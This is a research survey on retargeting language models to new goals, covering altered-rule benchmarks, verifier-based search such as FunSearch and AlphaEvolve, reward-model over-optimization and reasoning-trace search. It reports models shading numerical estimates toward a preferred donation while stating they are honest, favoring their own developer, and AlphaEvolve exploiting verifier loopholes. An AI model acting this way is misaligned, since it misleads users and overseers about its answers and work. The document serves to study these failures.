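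Some models still plan less reliably when familiar names are replaced. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the relations in Blocksworld a few at a time while keeping the shortest solutions the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% when every relation had a new name. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible.

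### Tasks with altered rules

Disguising the names leaves the underlying goal unchanged. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, instead changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks and explained the new rules in the prompt. These are some of GPT-4's results when it reasoned step by step:

| Task | Usual rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | 98.2% in base 10 | 38.6% in base 9 |
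| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | 87.8% | 53.6% with knights and bishops swapped |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | 100% | 61% with a new rule for numbers |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 did little better than chance once the pieces were swapped. It correctly answered every simple question about where the swapped pieces started, so it had not misread the prompt, but it failed to apply the change over four moves.

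The card game SET comes closest to a new objective, because its altered version changes what counts as a solution. In the standard game, a player looks for three cards that are all the same or all different in each feature. The altered version requires exactly two of the cards to show the same number.

Examples helped more than explanation. Given 16 worked additions in base 9, GPT-4 raised its accuracy to 88.4%, still below its 99.9% in base 10.

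Models newer than GPT-4 have similar difficulties, as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did with atomic chess. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) shows that unusual positions can cause trouble even under the ordinary rules. With reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 4.6 gave illegal or unreadable moves in 2.2% of well-known positions and 72.0% of positions with randomly placed pieces.

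The rules and the goal stayed the same in that test, so a drop in performance under altered rules may come partly from unfamiliar inputs. Reasoning helps with both altered rules and unfamiliar inputs. A moderate amount of reasoning reduced the average severity of GPT-5's errors on the random positions by 65%.

### Reversed objectives

In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) showed 14 models the final boards of four simple games, including tic-tac-toe and Reversi, and asked who had won or lost. Alam varied only the objective, giving the usual rule in half the prompts and the opposite rule, such as "the player with fewer pieces wins", in the other half.

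When the models answered without reasoning, their average accuracy was 67.1% under the usual rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored higher under both, at 88.0% and 76.4%, but showed a similar gap. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more accurate under the reversed rules.

Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the invented words KAP and POM. For example, a prompt might say that the player with fewer pieces is KAP, then ask which player is KAP. The gap nearly disappeared, with accuracy at 65.4% under the usual rules and 63.1% under the reversed ones. It returned when the prompt added that KAP meant a favorable outcome. The models could apply the reversed rule, but the idea of winning made them more likely to apply the usual one. Reasoning alone raised accuracy under both rules without closing the gap. Combined with the invented words, it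 closed the gap almost completely, with accuracy at 84.8% under the usual rules and 84.1% under the reversed ones.

These models judged finished games and didn't play any, but the scoring step of Tree of Thoughts also requires judging. If someone used that method to lose at tic-tac-toe on purpose, a model that confused the winner with the loser would steer the search toward the old goal of winning. Neutral wording might be an easy way to reduce the problem.

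Further training on one version of the rules improved a model's accuracy on that version but lowered its accuracy on the opposite version. Training on both versions improved accuracy on both, which supports the idea that a model follows new goals better when it has been trained on varied ones.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions that go against habits from training, such as writing code without comments or answering a question incorrectly on purpose. Scores for deliberately wrong answers ranged from 93.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Reasoning again mattered, as one large Qwen model scored 58.4% in its reasoning version and 21.9% in its ordinary version.

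Giving a wrong answer takes little skill, so low scores on this task mostly reflect habit. To force an unwilling opponent to checkmate it, a model must both follow the new goal and plan well toward it, and none of these tests measures those two abilities together.

### When trained preferences compete with the prompt

A model can understand an instruction and still give an answer that serves a different goal. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had a bet with a friend, and that they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. Other prompts swapped the two causes.

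The threshold was the median of the model's own estimates without the bet, so an unaffected model would land on the good side about half the time. Betley and colleagues measured

bias = 2(p − 0.5)

where p is the share of estimates on the good side. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, which means that roughly 90% of their estimates favored the good cause. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the leading models, at 0.16, or 58%.

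In one example, an estimate below 40 million spots would help the good cause. In a summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, the estimate falls from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, with repeated statements that the answer is honest. This resembles a search that uses the wrong test, since the model revised its assumptions until the estimate fell below 40 million. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often stated openly that they were taking the donation into account.

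The bet is an imperfect test of trained preferences because a model could reasonably infer that the user hopes for the good donation, in which case the prompt itself contains two goals. Betley and colleagues tried a version in which the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models still favored the user, though less strongly, so a tendency to please the user may explain part of the effect.

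Another test avoids this problem by changing only the name of a company. A user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues describe many of the biases they found as small. They also warn against ranking models by these results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude and because a model with a low score may simply have weaker preferences.

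A clearer instruction sometimes removes a coding agent's bias toward its own developer's models. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labeled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher grades to answers labeled as Claude's than to those labeled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's Codex favored the GPT-4o label on one of two datasets. Asking for fair grades removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

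## What changes when an external verifier holds the objective?

Language models sometimes apply a familiar goal instead of a new one, or let a preference from training bias an answer. Many systems therefore leave the scoring to an external verifier. The language model proposes a solution, the verifier scores it, and the score guides the next proposal. An engineer can change the objective by replacing the verifier. The length of the search still depends on what the model tends to propose. A long search can also end in an answer that exploits a mistake in the verifier.

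### Checking plans with a program

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a loop of this kind for planning problems:

1. A language model writes a plan.
2. A set of critics checks it. Hard critics test whether the plan works, for example whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Soft critics judge qualities such as style, and can be language models themselves.
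3. A controller turns the criticisms into a new prompt, which may contain only the verdict or a list of every error.
4. The model writes another plan, and the loop continues until every hard critic accepts one.

Any plan that passes the hard critics is correct, provided that their description of the task is correct, but the model must first propose such a plan. With language models of the time and an exact plan checker, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds. It solved about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the names. The checker was equally exact in both cases, but the models rarely proposed a good plan without the familiar words.

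Newer language models can plan by themselves, contrary to another claim by Kambhampati and colleagues. But even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about a third of the plain problems in tests by Corrêa and colleagues, and a checker would catch those failures before anyone acted on them.

### A new scoring function for each problem

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses the same division of labor to make mathematical discoveries. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, first applied it to the problem of finding the largest cap set. A cap set is a collection of points, on a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three on a line.

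In FunSearch, the user supplies an "evaluate" function, which returns the size of a valid set. The language model writes a short program that gives each point a priority, and a fixed program adds points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. FunSearch prompts the model with two earlier programs, the lower-scoring one first, to get the next version. It develops several separate populations of programs. Every four hours it discards the worse half of the populations and restarts each from a top program in one of the surviving populations.

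FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then gave it a different problem, packing items as they arrive into as few bins as possible. The switch required a new `evaluate` function and a new starting program, but no further training of the language model. On the largest test, with 100,000 items, the resulting rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for a standard rule.

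AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, edits whole programs instead of single functions and uses stronger language models. It needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, summarize the arrangement as a human defining "what" and the system working out "how". They gave it many different objectives:

| What the scoring function measured | Result |
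|---|---|
| Multiplications needed to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers | 48, one fewer than a method from 1969 |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 593, one more than the previous record |
| Computing capacity that a scheduler leaves unusable | recovered 0.7% of Google's total |
| Running time of a program used to train Gemini | 23% faster on average |

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied the system to code for computing on encrypted data, again by supplying instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Google now sells access to AlphaEvolve, and customers set the goal by specifying their own metrics, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version developed outside Google, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

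Setting up a new objective can be quick. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and spent an average of at most a few hours preparing each one.

### A theorem as the objective

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. The objective is the theorem to be proved, and a user changes it by stating a different theorem.

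Georgiev and colleagues used Lean at the end of a chain of three AI systems. AlphaEvolve found a way to construct small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional space with finitely many points. Deep Think, a reasoning system, derived a formula for the size of these sets and proved it. AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean, which accepted it. Deep Think also produced a proof for four dimensions. Lean could have checked a formal version, but the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof to translate in 2025, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

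Lean's verdict also gives a search little guidance, because Lean rejects a proof that fails at the last step just as it rejects nonsense. For this reason, Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch.

### What a new verifier leaves unchanged

Suppose each proposal has a probability p of satisfying the verifier, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N proposals succeeds is

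1 − (1 − p)^N

If each proposal has probability p of succeeding, a model with p = 0.1 needs 29 proposals for a 95% chance of at least one success, and a model with p = 0.0001 needs about 30,000. When p is small, the number is roughly 3/p. The same calculation applies to whole searches. Four of 140 FunSearch runs found the cap set of 512 points, so repeating the experiment would take about 104 runs for a 95% chance of finding it.

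Replacing the verifier changes which proposals count as successes, and therefore the success rate p, but not what the model proposes. If a new goal requires answers that the model almost never writes, the search may take more compute than the engineer has, even if the engineer states the goal exactly.

Even with the same verifier, results depend on the proposer. On one of the easier problems, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, though it cost less overall. On a harder problem, constructing Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. In one version of that problem, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the best known result until the researchers told it what size of set was possible. It then quickly found sets close to that size, although the prompt didn't explain how to build them.

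### How feedback makes rare solutions easier to find

A search can reach an unlikely solution much sooner if the verifier rewards partial progress. Suppose a solution needs four changes to a program, and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. The chance of making all four in one proposal is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, so a 95% chance of success takes about 30,000 proposals. If the score rises with each correct change and the system keeps the improved program, the model can make the changes one at a time. A 95% chance of success then takes 76 proposals.

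Experiments support the idea, although real problems rarely divide so neatly. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of building on its best results, AlphaEvolve did worse on both problems they tested. It also did worse on matrix multiplication when it used only a small language model, so evolution reduces but does not remove the dependence on the proposer.

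The scoring function has to reward partial progress. One of Georgiev and colleagues' problems was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching cylinders, which gives no credit for moving two of them closer together. Someone who changes the objective may therefore need to find a score that measures progress toward the new objective as well as success.

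### Selecting answers with a reward model

No program can exactly test whether an answer is helpful or a summary is good. Developers often use a reward model instead, which is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

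Reward-guided decoding aims to apply the reward while the model is writing. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give the ideal form, in which each complete answer y to a prompt x has the probability

π*(y | x) = π(y | x) · exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z

Here π is the original model, r is the predicted reward, λ sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that π almost never gives stays unlikely unless its reward is very high.

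A program would have to add up the rewards of every possible continuation to choose even the next word this way, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. A network could estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out, but that network would be a value function and would need retraining whenever the reward changed.

Best-of-N avoids the problem by scoring only finished answers. A softer version picks one of the N answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ r), where r is the answer's score. A small λ keeps the results close to the original model's, and a very large λ makes them the same as best-of-N's.

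### A longer search finds more of the scorer's errors

The formula for finding a rare success also applies to finding a rare mistake. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score from the reward model. The chance of drawing at least one such answer is 1% with 10 samples and 63% with 1,000. If one is drawn, best-of-N will choose it or another answer with the same score. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

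Researchers call the resulting loss of quality over-optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it by replacing human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, optimized a language model against the smaller models, and tracked its gold score.

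They measured how far the optimized model had moved from the original by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to answers. For best-of-N, it is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two formulas:

- best-of-N: R = d (α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data generally produced better gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula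 also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

More recent work shows how large the losses can be. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model answer reasoning questions and used a reward model to choose among up to 512 answers. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly:

| Test | Best result at any N | Reward model at N = 512 | With a penalty for unusual answers, N = 512 |
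|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

The first two columns of results use the reward model alone. The penalty in the last column comes from a second network, which learned to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers to GSM8K questions. When that prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can judge, so the program lowers the answer's score. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked even better.

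This penalty could hinder retargeting, because a very different goal may require unusual answers and the penalty pushes the search back toward the model's usual ones. MuZero's old prior similarly kept its search near familiar moves.

Over-optimization doesn't always occur. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the true reward either rises throughout as N grows, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Their method finds the best N for a given reward model, but it needs a sample of answers with true scores, perhaps from a better and more expensive judge.

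Better data helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable improvement in true reward, which is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit. By this formula, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 40%. In experiments over that range, the predicted dependence on M fitted the results well, though for the smallest reward model a formula with log M in place of its square root fitted about equally well.

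A learned safety filter can have the same weakness. According to *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026), the filter mistakenly accepts some unsafe answers, and choosing the accepted answer with the highest reward can make these errors more common in the final output.

### Best-of-N compared with training on the same reward

Best-of-N exploits the reward model's errors more than reinforcement learning does at the same KL distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N also improves the true score faster at first, so its output quality rises and then falls over a shorter KL distance.

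This doesn't make training the safer method, because the two methods diverge from the original model in very different ways. Best-of-N only selects from the original model's outputs, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of N, so reaching a divergence of 20 would take about 1.3 billion samples per question. Reinforcement learning changes the model a little at every step and can reach a much larger divergence, though some of it comes from changes that don't affect the reward.

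Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. At equal scores from the imperfect reward model, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between predicted and true reward but reached a higher peak true reward.

Retargeting a model with best-of-N, unlike training it on a new reward, leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the new reward turns out to be flawed, an engineer can lower N or replace the scorer, while a model trained on that reward needs further training or an earlier copy of its weights.

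### Exact verifiers and wrong specifications

One reply to these results is that over-optimization comes from approximate scorers, and an exact verifier has no errors for search to exploit. A longer search won't make Lean accept an invalid proof. The plan checker used by Kambhampati and colleagues guarantees that every accepted plan works in its model of the task. With such a verifier, drawing more samples takes more compute but can't make the result worse.

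The guarantee covers only what the verifier tests. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the scoring instead of real solutions. Some loopholes arose because the verifier checked a condition only at selected points when it should hold everywhere. If a function has to be positive, for example, a search can find one that is positive at every tested point but negative in between, and the verifier will score it as if it met the condition.

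Careful design can close some of these gaps. When Novikov and colleagues searched for ways to multiply matrices, their evaluator rounded every number to the nearest multiple of 0.5 before checking the result, so a method that was only approximately right couldn't pass. When AlphaEvolve sped up part of a language model's code, the team tested each change on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed the final version was correct for all inputs.

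Lean can't detect this kind of error either. If a user leaves out a condition when translating a conjecture into formal language, Lean may accept a valid proof of a much easier theorem.

Many goals also have no exact test. AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that need manual experiments, and even in mathematics, people may not know all their requirements at the start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system produced valid solutions.

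## Do reasoning models search when they think?

An external verifier scores only what a model proposes, but reasoning models already do some checking before they propose anything. Reinforcement learning strengthens their habit of writing a long chain of thought, in which they often try an option, reject it and go back. This text can contain every part of an explicit search, but in published traces the search is usually shallow and unsystematic, and the model relies on its trained weights to judge which options look promising. A new goal in the prompt can change the test that the final answer must pass without improving those judgments.

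### What counts as a search

A chain of thought counts as explicit search only if it has the same parts as a planner's search: several candidates, predicted outcomes, an evaluation of those outcomes, and a choice that depends on the evaluation. A chain of thought that works through a single calculation doesn't qualify, however long it is, because it has only one candidate. One that compares five options doesn't qualify either if the model would have given the same answer without the comparison. Reading the chain of thought can't show whether the answer depended on the comparison, so researchers have to change the text and see whether the answer changes too.

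Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, divide the process more finely. They include backtracking, or returning to an earlier point to try something else. They also separate the goal check, which tests whether a state is the goal, from the heuristic, which estimates how far away the goal is.

They tested the idea on Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target number varies. One of their example traces starts with 74, 24, 36 and 44 and has a target of 18:

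1. The search tries five first operations. One is 74 − 44 = 30, which leaves 24, 36 and 30.
2. From there it tries five second operations. One is 36 − 24 = 12, which leaves 30 and 12.
3. It backtracks to the other four first operations and tries five second operations after each.
4. It returns to 30 and 12, calculates 30 − 12 = 18 and notes that this equals the target.

| Part of a search | In this trace |
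|---|---|
| Several candidates | yes, 5 first operations and 25 second ones |
| Predicted outcomes | yes, the numbers left after each operation |
| Evaluation | partly, since the goal check is written out but the heuristic isn't |
| Choice | yes, the search stops when a result equals 18 |

The text gives no reason for the order in which the search follows up the five first operations. The order fits one of the heuristics behind the training data, the gap between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers. The gaps, in order, are 72, 88, 88, 112 and 112. A conventional program calculates this gap with a formula, but a language model that learns from such traces has to absorb the heuristic into its weights. The text then has the form of a search, but the judgment of which partial results are promising is amortized. Even the goal check depends on the weights, because the model has to write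 "equal" only when the numbers are equal.

### Learning to search from examples

Gandhi and colleagues used 12 simple search programs to write 500,000 traces, of which only 57% reached the target. They trained one small language model on these traces and another on a correct solution to every problem, without the dead ends. On new sets of numbers, the first model solved 51.3% of problems and the second solved 25.7%.

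The researchers had also kept about 10% of the target numbers out of training. The model trained on searches had a similar advantage on those targets, so it could search for a number that had never been its goal in training. This is a mild form of run-time retargeting, since every goal was still to reach a number between 10 and 100.

Further training on correct solutions raised accuracy by about five or six percentage points. The improved models also solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the 12 programs had solved, so they did more than imitate the programs they learned from.

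*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Searchformer, a model trained on records of searches by the route-finding algorithm A\*. It found optimal solutions to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles. After further training, it needed up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the version of A\* it had first imitated. The reduction presumably comes from what the model learned about Sokoban, which might not suit a different goal.

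### Chess search outside and inside a model

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares a search program that calls a language model with a search that the model writes out itself. The model learned only from text records of board games. Given a chess position and a move, it predicts the next position, the legal moves there and the value of each move. It learned to predict these values from Stockfish's evaluations.

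In external search, a separate program ran a Monte Carlo tree search and called the model at each new position. For internal search, the researchers fine-tuned the model on search trees written as text. The model then wrote a whole tree and chose a move in a single response.

| Type of search | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2875 or 2923, depending on how the program reads the predicted values |
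| Internal, up to 4 moves wide and 2 deep | about 2870 to 2930, rising with the size of the search |
| External, 100 simulations | 2988 |
| External, 2,000 simulations | 3209 |

Internal search added far less than external search, but it was far smaller. A tree 4 moves wide and 2 deep contains only 20 positions after the starting one. Schultz and colleagues also warn that the external ratings are too generous, because they come from a scale for blitz chess, while a search of 2,000 simulations took about 12 minutes per move.

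The model built a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions. In an example from the paper's first version, the model plays Black and initially gives a queen move to d6 a 55% chance of winning, a queen capture on g6 52% and a rook move 50%. It then predicts White's best reply to each move, after which Black's chances are 50%, 66% and 50%. The model switches to the capture, the only winning move.

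This trace contains all four parts of a search, and the written evaluation changes the choice. But the 34% is a learned estimate of White's chances when both players are trying to win. If Black wanted to be checkmated, the model would need new estimates. Nobody could ask the model in plain English to lose, either, because it had learned no ordinary language. Schultz and colleagues consider it an open question how to build good value functions for general conversation.

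### How systematically do reasoning models explore?

The Countdown and chess models learned from well-organized searches. General reasoning models explore more freely, and their traces are less orderly. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examined early reasoning models on a mathematics problem and described one that attempted a full solution, then tried another approach if the first failed. This can still be a search over whole solutions, but it doesn't branch at each step.

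*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) reported that models missed important candidates, invented invalid ones and repeatedly explored the same ones. It argued that such wandering works on small problems but causes performance to fall exponentially as problems grow. For example, a model that overlooks the necessary option at 10% of its decisions would get through 5 decisions 59% of the time and 20 decisions only 12% of the time.

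Models also misjudged when to stop. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they often found the answer to an easy puzzle early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, they often settled on a wrong answer early and used the rest of their reasoning on it. These results describe models from the first half of 2025, and planning scores have risen a lot since then. The results are better evidence that exploration is a learned habit than of what current models can solve.

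Later studies turned traces into diagrams that a program can measure. *ReJump* (2025) represents a trace as a tree of partial solutions, together with the model's jumps between them. Short jumps mean the model is exploring variations of one idea, and long jumps mean it is moving between ideas.

### Lookahead that doesn't affect the move

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a model's written search determines its choice. Language models played four-in-a-row, in which players place pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board and try to complete a line of four. The prompt explained the rules and the goal. GPT-5 then converted 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models into search trees.

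The models' maximum search depth averaged 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves. Estimates for people playing the same game range from 4 to 6, but researchers inferred those from people's choices rather than reading them from a trace. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of first moves considered, depth didn't help predict which models won.

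They then tested how the models used their trees. They scored each position with a function h(s), which counts features such as unblocked lines of two or three pieces. For a position after the model's own move, where the opponent plays next, the value was

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min V(s′)

where s′ ranges over the opponent's replies in the tree. Here γ sets how much the later positions count. At γ = 1 the choice depends on the ends of the predicted lines, and at γ = 0 it depends only on how the board looks right after the first move. The best fit was close to zero for every model. When the two extremes predicted different moves and one of them was right, the shortsighted version was right 1,236 times and the full search 512 times.

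Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had the models choose again. Deleting the whole discussion of the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed it in about 1% of turns or fewer. When they put back only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Also restoring the deeper lookahead lowered that rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

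The reasoning therefore affected the move, but most of the written lookahead did not. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may be unable to pass values back through a long text, or may have learned to discount distant predictions, which could be sensible for a planner with an inaccurate world model. The study covers one game and excludes the leading proprietary models, whose developers publish only summaries of their reasoning. Models can also explore without writing anything down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a small model backtracked internally in 32% of cases.

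### Finding the right candidate in Go

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Go life-and-death problems, in which the player has to save or capture a group of stones and one move usually decides the result. The models either chose the first move from four options or had to find it themselves. The paper compared them with an unguided tree search and with KataGo, a strong Go program whose search uses a neural network.

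| Correct first moves | Easy, four options | Easy, no options | Hard, four options | Hard, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided tree search | 33% | 5% | 22% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52% | 28% | 34% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 33% | 19% |
| KataGo | 97% | 49% | 58% | 43% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that language models remain far behind KataGo, which is true of the hard problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than KataGo on easy problems without options. KataGo may have been at a disadvantage on those because it was trained to win whole games, so the move it chose could be elsewhere on the board.

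The paper scores the efficiency of each search as

100 × [0.5 (1 − W) + 0.3 F + 0.2 (1 − R)]

where W measures effort wasted on wrong moves, F rewards hitting on the right move early, and R rises the later that move comes among the candidates. Stronger models scored higher. But a model that recognized the right move immediately would also score well while hardly searching, so the measure gives credit for a good policy prior as well as for good search.

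The two studies' findings on search breadth seem to conflict. In four-in-a-row, models that considered more moves won more often, while in Go the better models concentrated on the right move. The tasks may explain the difference, since a wider search is more useful when several moves are reasonable. Neither study found that the better models were better because they looked further ahead.

### What a new goal changes

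| Part of the reasoning | Effect of a new goal in the prompt | What still comes from training |
|---|---|---|
| Final test | the model can check results against the new goal | reading the goal correctly and checking accurately |
| Predicted outcomes | little needs to change if the rules stay the same | knowledge of the rules and skill at applying them |
| Candidates | the model can look for options that suit the goal | which options come to mind first |
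| Judging partial progress | the model can reason about what would help | most estimates of what looks promising |
| Depth, backtracking and stopping | usually none, unless the prompt asks for it | habits from earlier problems |

The final test is the easiest part to redirect, as the new Countdown targets showed. But a model can still fall back on the usual goal, as in Alam's experiments, or work toward one the user didn't set, as in Betley and colleagues' giraffe example.

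The candidates a model considers are harder to redirect. Bai and colleagues also tested Logos, a language model trained on whole games of Go played by KataGo. When they gave it a local problem, it often played elsewhere on the board, as if it were still playing a full game. General reasoning models have been trained on far more varied goals, but much of that training is in mathematics and code, where a program can check the final answer. Habits such as trying one full solution after another suit those tasks, but they may work badly when a wrong step has serious consequences or when there is no clear sign that the search is finished.

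A model can partly make up for poor initial judgments by reasoning in writing about what a new goal requires, but only if its conclusions affect its choices. In the atomic chess tests, models sometimes concluded that a move was bad under the new rules and played it anyway, and the four-in-a-row models made little use of their lookahead.

Apart from the new Countdown targets, none of these studies changed the goal and compared the searches before and after. Four-in-a-row would be a good game for such a test. The board and moves would stay the same, but the first player to complete a line would lose. The extracted trees would show whether a model considers different moves under the new rule, and the fitted values would show whether it still treats three in a row as progress.

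## Which form does frontier training favor?

Reasoning models combine trained judgment with a shallow search in text, and training at the leading AI companies strengthens both. It makes a model more likely to reach the right answer on its first attempt and teaches it to use more computation on each attempt. So far this training has favored amortized policies that reason at length over planners with a separate, replaceable objective. The reasons involve what training can build inside a network and what compute costs.

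### When training should produce a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when a trained network would run its own search, with an objective encoded in its weights. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer.

Their main condition is a wide variety of tasks. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. The network will face N kinds of situation, and each needs a different policy. Training spends f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits at run time, and divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

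(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, suppose P is 1,000 and a search of x bits takes x² bits to build. With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5, and stored tuning supplies 97.5 of the 102.5 bits that each situation gets. With 60 kinds, the best x is 30, and stored tuning supplies 1.7 of the 31.7 bits.

The model assumes that learning to handle one situation doesn't help with any other. Zhang and colleagues made the same assumption in their worst case for imitation. But the tasks people give to language models overlap a lot, so the effective N is much smaller than the number of different prompts.

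Pressure to compress also favors search. The route through one long maze takes more space to write down than a general procedure for solving mazes. If training favors simple networks, it might produce a solver for all mazes even when the training data contain only one. Memory also favors search, because a search has to store intermediate results.

Pressure for speed works against search. If training penalizes slow networks, Hubinger and colleagues expect training to work out useful heuristics in advance and store them in the network. Shah's objection that search wastes computation is similar. Training also changes a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

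Chess offers a partial test. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. Networks have since reached master strength in a single pass, and Leela's networks show signs of looking ahead. But they still miss many long checkmates, so any search they have learned is far weaker than a chess engine's.

### The limited depth of a single pass

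A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces its next piece of text. A chain of thought gets around this limit by letting the model write down an intermediate result and read it back as input for the next step (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

Written reasoning gives the model the memory and extra time that Hubinger and colleagues thought favor search. Language models also meet other conditions on their list, since they train on varied tasks and learn from text by people, who often plan. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a system able to model human planning might reuse the same machinery for its own planning. On this theory, search should appear in written reasoning before it appears in a single pass.

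### The price of a stored answer

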